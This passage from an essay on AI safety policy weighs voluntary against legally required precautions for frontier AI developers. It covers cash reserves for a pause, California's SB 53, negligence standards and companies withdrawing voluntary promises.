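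A company could prepare financially for a pause. Anthropic promised in 2023 to manage its finances so that it could afford one, and a developer could make such a promise checkable by holding a cash reserve of a stated size. The reserve would cover lost sales but wouldn't win back customers who had left for a rival.

### Why some rules should stay voluntary

Legislators can easily write a bad rule for a technology that changes every few months. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), warns that governments that act too early may entrench policies that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is a compromise in which companies design their own precautions and the state collects evidence for later laws. AEI also defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point, arguing that detailed rules would fall behind the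 technology.

Wildeford compares this with aviation in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, noting that airlines adopted many safety practices before governments required them. AI has followed the same path much faster, since California wrote frontier safety policies into law only two years after Anthropic published the first one. If legislators had written the details of Anthropic's first policy into law in 2023, developers might still be running tests that Anthropic has since found uninformative.

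Voluntary practices can also gain legal force without a new law. When a court decides whether a company was negligent, it often looks at what similar companies do. If most developers test whether their models can help someone build biological weapons, a developer that skips the tests and causes harm will find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care. This gives even a developer that has promised nothing a reason to follow its rivals' better practices. It may also make companies reluctant to adopt a new practice that could later be used against them.

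Wildeford doubts that AI leaves enough time for this process. A dam collapse in Pennsylvania killed 78 people in 1911 and led to the state's first dam safety law, but an AI catastrophe might be too large to learn from in that way. Companies can also withdraw a voluntary promise before it becomes law. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons but removed the promise in 2025, citing competition.

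These arguments favour leaving untested precautions voluntary, since companies need freedom to find out what works. They apply less to reporting a break-in or letting inspectors see an unredacted report. Developers already know how to do both, and neither requires them to hold back a model while a rival releases one.
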